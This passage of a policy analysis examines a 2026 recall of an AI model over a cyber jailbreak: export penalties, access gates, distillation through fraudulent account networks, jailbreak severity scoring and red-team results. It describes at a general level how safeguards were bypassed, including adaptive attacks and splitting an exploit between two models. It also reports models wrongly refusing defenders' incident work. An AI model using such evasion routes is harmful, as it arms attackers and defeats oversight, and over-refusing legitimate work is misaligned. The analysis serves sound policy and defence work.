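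Even a small number of errors can be expensive under the export rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose a civil penalty for each violation of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce can also take away a company's right to export. It doesn't have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules. In a 1993 case involving Iran Air, the D.C. Circuit accepted civil penalties without such knowledge under the 2018 Act's predecessor.

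If each of the 3,333 people in the example counted as one violation, the maximum penalty, at $300,000 per violation, would be about $1 billion. If every conversation counted separately, the maximum would be far higher. Commerce would be very unlikely to ask for that much, because its guidelines reduce penalties for companies that have serious compliance programmes and report their own mistakes. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over about $1.1 billion in sales to the Chinese company Huawei, well below twice the value of those sales. Anthropic could also have argued that using a hosted model is not an export at all.

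But Anthropic would have been making that argument as a defendant. Criminal penalties for wilful violations include up to twenty years in prison, and a company might struggle to call its violations accidental if it kept its service running knowing that its check let thousands of people through. Anthropic also had only a few hours on a Friday evening to decide. It switched off two new models and left the older ones running, which caused a loss it could roughly estimate but avoided a liability of unknown size.

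Commerce could have made a partial service much safer for Anthropic to offer by telling it which checks were acceptable and promising not to penalise the errors that remained. Banks also fail to catch every criminal, and regulators judge them partly on whether their controls were reasonable. Some foreign nationals would still have got through, so officials would have had to decide how many to tolerate.

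### How existing gates have held

Access rules for AI models have existed for years, and providers have had to fix some of them. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and ChatGPT is unavailable there too. RTÉ reports that some users in China still reach both through virtual private networks, which route a connection through another country. Companies could get access more easily by opening subsidiaries elsewhere. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report of a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore used to get round controls on American technology.

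In September 2025 Anthropic therefore changed its test from where a company is located to who controls it. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars a company from using Claude, wherever it operates, if its ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic does not sell. This includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such a country. The change could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

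The ownership rule works on companies that admit who owns them. A well-known group such as Alibaba or Tencent can hardly hide that it owns a subsidiary in Singapore, and its lawyers will probably tell it to stop using the service. The rule is harder to enforce against a customer willing to lie about who it is.

Less than six months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic gives no start dates, so some of the accounts may predate the ownership rule.

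The laboratories got access through commercial proxy services, which resell American models using networks of accounts. These networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's platform and several clouds, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in legitimate use.

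Anthropic caught the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. It found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and in DeepSeek's case it traced accounts to specific researchers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. But when Anthropic released a new model during that time, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

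These findings come from Anthropic, which uses them to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported, and they cover only what it detected. But OpenAI has given a similar account. According to Just Security, it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. How much the Chinese laboratories gained from this is a separate question.

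A laboratory training a model on Claude's answers needs a great many of them, so its traffic forms a pattern that Anthropic can look for. A spy who wants help with one attack might need only a few dozen answers and would leave no such pattern. Anthropic's methods are therefore much better at detecting large-scale copying than at finding the individual users the June order was supposed to exclude.

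After the campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes fraudsters exploited most. Trusted-access schemes such as OpenAI's could be exploited in the same way, because they rely partly on what applicants say about their work. A special route for researchers gives impostors a reason to pose as researchers, especially if it leads to a model with fewer safeguards.

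### Short lists of known organisations

A provider can avoid most of this by choosing its users in advance. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and it later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. With fewer than 200 customers, a provider can speak to each one, sign a contract that makes somebody responsible for access, and investigate any unusual account activity. It can also cut off one organisation without affecting the others, which Anthropic could not do with Fable 5's users in June.

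Even so, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it and had used it since. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group worked out where to find the model partly from information that had leaked earlier. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes.

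The evidence is fairly strong, but Anthropic did not confirm the access. According to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, the company said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. If the report is right, the people got in through Anthropic's supplier, not through any of the 40 organisations. A list of approved customers doesn't help much if contractors who aren't on the list can reach the model.

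David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. A simple formula supports him. If each person has the same small chance p of letting an outsider in, and n people have access, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a thousand, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with 100 people, 63 per cent with 1,000 and more than 99 per cent with 5,000. The number of people with access therefore matters more than the number of organisations, and a provider can reduce the number of people by asking each organisation to name a few users.

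Lindner also concluded from the leak that China must already have breached Mythos, and the White House reportedly suspected a China-linked group in June. The forum users' access suggests that a capable intelligence service would have had a chance to get in, but it doesn't establish that China did. Still, the provider can close a leaked account once it learns of the leak.

Allow-lists therefore keep people out far better than open enrolment does, but they do so by excluding almost everyone. Fewer than 200 organisations got the restricted model, whereas Anthropic said the June recall affected hundreds of millions of people. Large companies with security departments are the easiest to vet, but a rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need the model just as badly. Lindner worried that smaller firms would struggle most against attackers who use AI.

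Lists also grow slowly if somebody has to approve each name, as happened with GPT-5.6. Stan traces that arrangement to OpenAI's conversations with the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office. If officials could clear 50 customers a day, they would need 200 working days to clear 10,000 business customers. If they examined each customer less carefully to go faster, the list would gradually become open enrolment. An allow-list therefore suits the first stage of a release. It is much less useful for a model that the public already has, because it would amount to a recall for nearly all of the model's users.

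### What a sudden cut-off costs customers

Each customer who loses a model has to find everything that depends on it. In June, Greenberg Traurig advised that companies might need to check tools that called Fable 5 in the background, abbreviated model names, rules that send requests to the newest model, and suppliers that could keep routing requests to a suspended model.

When a company changes to another model, the replacement may fail on work that the first model did well. A company in a regulated industry may have to repeat its tests on the new model before relying on it. Greenberg Traurig also warned that customers' contracts and limits on data handling might require a review before any switch. A careful company could therefore be without a working system for some time, even when a good substitute is available.

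A full change of provider can take months, as the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic shows. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-June, about three months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company, that the department had by its own count moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Up to a third might still have remained. The Pentagon's task was harder than most because it was abandoning all of Anthropic's models at once, but it also had unusual resources and had publicly committed to leaving.

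Customers who lost Fable 5 could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online, and few could have built much around Fable 5 because it had been available for only three days. A recall can therefore probably do more harm than the June one did. Recalling a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would leave them with much more to repair, especially if the order also covered its closest substitutes.

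Anthropic's share prospectus warns that government action could reduce its revenue, cause disruption and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that the prospectus also warns that future rules could stop Anthropic from serving users who have links to China and require it to build technical access controls.

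A government could spare customers much of the disruption by giving notice. Even a week would let a hospital test a replacement and switch over at a quiet time. But misusers would get the same week, so notice makes sense for a weakness they cannot quickly exploit, but very little sense for one they are already using. Customers who cannot count on notice can keep a second provider's model tested and ready, although they would pay to maintain a backup they may never use.

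## Can anyone measure a model's safeguards well enough to decide a recall?

Whether a recall is justified, and how much notice customers can safely get, both depend on how serious the weakness is. In June, officials and Anthropic examined the same bypass and disagreed about how serious it was. Testers can measure fairly well how often a model's safeguards block harmless work, but it is much harder to measure how far a determined attacker could get.

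### Where a classifier draws the line

A safety classifier in effect scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the provider picks the score at which blocking begins. Lowering that threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two layers of screening. A small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic, and a second AI model examines anything suspicious.

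Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a network to test it, are daily work for security professionals, and the request may look the same whether or not the network's owner has agreed. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block these first two groups. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign uses include debugging and responding to an intrusion.

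Anthropic's "safety margin" consists largely of these low-risk requests, and for Fable 5 the company made it much larger than in any earlier launch.

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but also flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 99,999 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is:

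99 / (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.001

About one flag in a thousand is correct. If the provider raised the threshold so that the classifier caught 90% of harmful requests and flagged only 0.1% of the rest, false alarms would fall to about 10,000, but ten harmful requests would get through instead of one. That might be a good trade if the ten were requests for phishing emails, but a terrible one if they were requests for help attacking a power grid.

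A second check on flagged requests would make a larger share of blocks correct. If it kept 99% of the harmful requests blocked and released 99% of the harmless ones, about 98 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests would stay blocked, so about one block in eleven would be correct. Real systems probably do worse, because different detectors often flag the same harmless requests.

An official therefore learns very little about the number of attackers from hearing that a provider blocked 100,000 suspicious requests in a week. The provider can estimate its false alarms by sampling what it blocked, but its catch rate is harder to estimate because it doesn't know which harmful requests it missed. It has to test with attacks that somebody has already thought of, while a recall is likely to follow an attack that the testers missed.

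### Testing the Amazon bypass

After the June order, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the single exploit demonstration.

If these results are right, an attacker would have gained nothing from those particular answers. A wider bypass would have exposed much more. In one of Anthropic's tests, which used flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards built a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

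Anthropic itself measured the new classifier's block rate of more than 99%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 69 times would have an even chance of getting through at least once. But that many attempts might attract attention, and Anthropic says the few successes may yield too little detail to help an attacker. More importantly, the figure applies to one specific technique, and a variation on it could succeed more often. Anthropic also gave no figure for the extra false alarms that the new classifier causes in ordinary coding, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the block rate.

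The closest thing to an outside check is CAISI's judgment that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", which the public knows only from Anthropic's summary. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter article, says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic didn't claim this in its announcement.

CAISI's praise and the NSA's reported warning that someone could remove the guardrails could both be right. A model's safeguards can be stronger than any rival's and still fail against enough expert effort. To decide on a recall, officials need to know how much effort that takes, and neither agency has published an estimate.

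In September Anthropic relaxed what its safeguards block. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a more capable successor, says that all users can have the new model search source code for vulnerabilities. The model may also write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, but Anthropic still blocks working exploits and searches of compiled programs, which it considers more typical of attackers. Much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get in June was an ordinary feature less than three months later, and no new recall followed. Whether a model's behaviour counted as a safeguard failure therefore depended partly on what its developer had chosen to block, though officials may still have been right to worry in June about what else the bypass could reach.

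### A scale for jailbreaks

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for comparing jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding up scores on four criteria:

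- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that switched off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would rate CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, taken from tutorials, would rate CJS-0.

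An invented case shows how the scoring works. After a day of skilled prompting, a researcher gets a hosted model to write attacks on several unknown flaws in one brand of office router. The researcher tells only the developer, but a month later someone posts a ready-made version online. The table uses a simplified version of Anthropic's scoring. Each criterion runs from 0 to 4, a total of 0 is CJS-0, and each higher level covers four points.

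| Criterion | When the researcher reports it | After the version online |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3: it speeds up even experts | 3 |
| Breadth | 1: it works on one brand of router | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1: it takes a day of skilled prompting | 3: it works within a few tries |
| Discoverability | 0: two parties know of it, and both keep it secret | 4: anyone can find it |
| Total | 5, or CJS-2 | 11, or CJS-3 |

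If free scanning tools could later find the same flaws and public attack code appeared, the capability gain would drop to zero. Under Anthropic's rules, scoring would stop there and the jailbreak would become CJS-0, even though the model's behavior had not changed. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found it before then would have been serious, but one that finds it today gives an attacker nothing new. A recall based on such a score should therefore lapse once the score falls.

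Assessors may raise a score if they think the sum understates the danger, for example because a technique has no near-term fix, but they may never lower it. In Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, weaker models could do everything the bypass unlocked. If so, the capability gain would be zero and the finding would rate CJS-0, which would favor the company that drafted the scale. Officials who feared that someone could widen the bypass would have had to argue for a higher score based on something nobody had yet demonstrated.

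*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed a different set of criteria while Fable 5 was still offline. Three of them resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single question from one that keeps working through a long task that the model carries out by itself. This is useful because a serious attack takes many steps. CNAS would also match the government's response to the severity, from a patch, to identity checks, to cutting off public access. But neither proposal sets the score at which a model should go offline, which is the decision officials faced in June.

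### Companies that grade themselves

Software security has used a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for about two decades. Resilient Cyber supports a shared language for jailbreaks but warns against treating the score as a measure of risk. It cites research finding that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, because the score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the flaw exposes. Anthropic's draft has a similar gap. The same jailbreak matters far more in a model that can operate a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

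The newsletter also objects that companies are writing the scale that would be used to score their own models. It favors a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks and is developing its own AI scoring system. The newsletter discloses that its author is a founding member of that project.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support Anthropic's scale but don't think developers should grade the jailbreaks that outsiders report to them. Developers like to publicize that their models withstood testing, so they have a reason to underrate successful attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published grading criteria and a way to appeal to an independent expert.

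Secrecy makes this worse. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay researchers for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and similar weapons, but require them to sign agreements that forbid disclosure outside the programme without permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave interpret these agreements as preventing a researcher from warning a government or another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unpaid, but anyone can report without signing such an agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies.

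Other AI companies may have nobody to receive reports of jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports and alert every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. A government alerted this way would depend less on chance than it did in June, when it heard from a company that happened to be one of Anthropic's partners.

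Adoption of the scale has been slow so far. Anthropic was using the four criteria in its safety reports by September, when it wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5. There is no public sign that OpenAI or the Commerce Department has adopted the scale.

### How long safeguards have held

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest public record of testing safeguards from outside the companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, though some took more work. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's announcement of the findings, adds that protection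 still varied between companies.

By January 2026 Anthropic had reported more than 1,700 hours of attacks on one of its defences without a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS. The next month AISI published an automated method that improves an attack using only the model's responses. In April AISI broke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a universal jailbreak that took six hours to develop. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

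Anthropic published AISI's interim results on Fable 5 in the system card at the model's launch. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days of work, the jailbreak also worked on some tasks with several steps, but the testers could not reliably complete long ones. Anthropic had said it expected its classifiers to withstand top experts for several days. Three days after the launch, it said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. AISI did not call its own jailbreak universal, so the statement may well be accurate, but it gave no indication of how far AISI had got.

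OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Yet AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of the same system card in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but by August Barton-Cooper and Gleave had described another universal jailbreak that got the released model to help with cyberattacks.

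Safeguards look much stronger in tests that use older or simpler attacks. The bug-bounty firm 0DIN tried its stock of known jailbreaks on three Claude models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the recall cut the Fable 5 test short. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts covering 7,826 harmful aims. Both models resisted most of them. Attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

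Safeguards have therefore become much better at stopping people who copy a known trick, and somewhat better at slowing experts. The hours in these tests don't form a reliable trend because the tasks and methods kept changing. AISI warned that its time on Fable 5 didn't measure the model's relative strength and couldn't be compared directly with its other tests.

Some systems' safeguards have held up, but mostly in tests that the developer ran or paid for. Trajectory Labs, under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak and no way to get a complete exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, however, its testers produced an exploit by having Fable 5.1 do harmless-looking parts of the work and a weaker model do the rest. Tests of a single model's safeguards can easily miss this kind of misuse. A recall would also do little to prevent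 it if, as Anthropic expects, weaker models could produce similar results unaided.

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proved in a June 2026 paper that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. The proof shows that a bypass always exists, but not how long it takes to find. A workable recall rule therefore has to depend on the effort a jailbreak takes and the harm it allows.

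### When defenders set off the alarm

Stricter safeguards can also hinder security work. In July, hosted models refused requests from Hugging Face's staff when speed mattered most, so the staff switched to an open-weight Chinese model, which MINT Research identifies as GLM-5.2. Those refusals were clear errors by Anthropic's standard, which lists analysing logs and responding to incidents among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should not block.

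Refusals were a common complaint by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and OpenAI acknowledged in July that they could also hinder harmless users. It now offers vetted defenders Daybreak Blue, which removes the system-level cyber safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red, which gives access to a model specially trained for security work. This helps companies that have already joined, but a company that hasn't joined when it discovers an intrusion may not have time to apply.

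Better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error at once. Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, and it resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about equally well. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes several weeks of rewriting a classifier's rules and retraining it so that more harmless biology gets through. Because such improvements take time, a developer whose model has been recalled, with a government waiting for a fix, will be tempted to widen the safety margin instead. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June did produce more false alarms.

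### The NSA or CAISI

Executive Order 14409 assigned the NSA to decide which models count as covered frontier models, using classified benchmarks. The agency knows how foreign intelligence services attack, and it can test a model against weaknesses it could not describe in public. Secret tests are also harder for developers to train towards. This matters because *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that models were outgrowing the existing cyber benchmarks.

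But those benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards hold, so they can show that a model needs strong safeguards but not whether a particular bypass justifies a recall. A company also can't challenge a benchmark result if it isn't allowed to see it.

The Atlantic Council would give CAISI the lead because it considers a standards body working under public agreements more transparent than classified benchmarking. CAISI already tests frontier models, including the safeguards on Fable 5, and can't restrict them, so it has less reason than an enforcement agency to find a problem. The Atlantic Council concedes that CAISI lacks money and a confirmed director, and worries that companies will stop sharing information with it if that information can trigger an order. CAISI's transparency is also limited because some of the agreements don't provide for publishing results.

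CNAS proposes that the two agencies jointly run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations on it, and test it against other companies' models before judging its severity. In June, this would have addressed the two disputed questions of whether someone could widen the bypass and whether rival models were just as exposed. It would also have forced the agencies to reconcile the NSA's warning with CAISI's praise.

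Someone would still have to sign the finding from a joint process. CAISI is the better choice, because it could publish its reasons and leave the NSA's evidence in a classified annex. It should also state the limits of its tests. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that results vary a great deal with the tools, time and expertise behind a test, and that safe tests cannot fully reproduce a real crisis. CAISI should report, for example, that a model's safeguards withstood two experts for three days, rather than call them "extraordinarily strong", so that officials have something specific to weigh against the drawbacks of a recall.

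## How long a capability stays scarce, and whether released weights can be withdrawn

However well officials measure a bypass, a recall achieves little if attackers can soon get the same help from another model. There is much stronger evidence that dangerous capabilities eventually spread than that they spread too fast for a delay to help, or that governments can do nothing once a model's weights are public. Sceptics of containment often treat these three claims as one.

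### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag between closed and open-weight models as the time from a closed model's release to the release of the first open-weight model that performs as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months for the period from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and measured the time since the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.

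Epoch's result depends heavily on how it defines "significantly". Epoch recalculated its index of benchmark scores on many random resamples of the data, and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

CAISI rates models with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time. In May, CAISI reported on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a newer model from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI.

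Other estimates use different tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, using 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks on whole networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index that combines cyber benchmarks. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted general score. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate from Mozilla.

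| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged over each day since January | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
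| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Mozilla's estimate for Chinese open-weight models | 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 90%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. Such training may not account for the whole difference, because strong models score closer to the maximum on the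 public test, which limits how far apart their scores can be.

A model can look much closer to the frontier on one test than on another. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and gave its score on the Artificial Analysis index as 60, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Claude Fable 5 had the same score in yaroslavvb's June snapshot. If the index did not change in between, the public could download a model that matched Fable 5's general score 80 days after Fable 5 came out. But Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities.

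All these figures are measured from the date a company releases its model. Epoch notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so the lag behind their in-house models is longer. This matters for a government that reviews models before release, because its testers could see a capability weeks or months before the release date.

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. Epoch's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so by its measure the general gap has since widened slightly. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from a range of six to ten months in 2025. Barry's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's new range, but it is based on a different set of tests.

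### Repeating what Mythos did

In July AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps in cyber ability, especially Mythos Preview's in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. An open-weight model four to seven months behind the trend should therefore have needed roughly eleven to fourteen months to match it. There would be no such delay if smaller or open models could already do what Mythos did.

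An attacker has to find a vulnerability in software and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. The claim that ordinary models can match Mythos is much stronger for finding vulnerabilities than for writing exploits. AISLE, a security start-up, tested models on vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, and even some small open models recognised several of them. But AISLE gave the models the relevant piece of code, while Mythos Preview had to work out where to look.

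Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A small model that recognises the flaw nine times in ten, but wrongly flags 5% of sound functions, would also raise about 500 false alarms. If a person needed an hour to check each one, the search would take about three months of full-time work. Pointing the model at the right function removes nearly all of that work, so AISLE's result shows that small models can understand these flaws, but not that they could have found them with a reasonable amount of work.

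The same caution applies to GLM-5.2. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, cites tests by the security company Semgrep and Wall Street Journal reporting that put the model in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted vulnerability detection.

Mythos Preview's record at finding bugs is also less clear than it first looked. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on the public register was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. Epoch notes that Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the rise may reflect higher spending rather than a better model. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which is heavily audited networking software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improves on them mostly by raising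 fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

The open models of early summer were, however, well behind at developing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to combine several weaknesses into a complete attack. The ExploitBench test gives a model a flawed version of the software that runs web pages in Chrome, together with the patch that fixes it. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on this test and Mythos Preview at 57%.

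Moonshot's Kimi K3 did a little better in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. But it completed the attack once in ten tries. If each try had a 10% chance of success, 22 tries would give an attacker a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Failed tries would be riskier against a real network, since the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

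Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights two weeks later. Citing the model card, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 between versions. The model also scored 84.5 on CyberGym, slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The CyberGym lead means little, because models are given a description of each flaw in that test, and Epoch suspects that the best models have reached its practical ceiling. The ExploitBench gain is much more important, although GLM-5.3 still trailed both American models there.

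In late September Anthropic concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has reasons to stress the danger of open weights, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

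Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and anyone could download GLM-5.3 from August 28. The most worrying part of Mythos Preview's ability was therefore unavailable to the public for 143 days, less than half as long as the trend suggested. Barry's longer lag is a reason not to assume that the two models are equal at every kind of hacking.

### Copied answers and scarce chips

How long the next capability stays scarce depends partly on how Chinese developers caught up. On September 8 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed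 American official said that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

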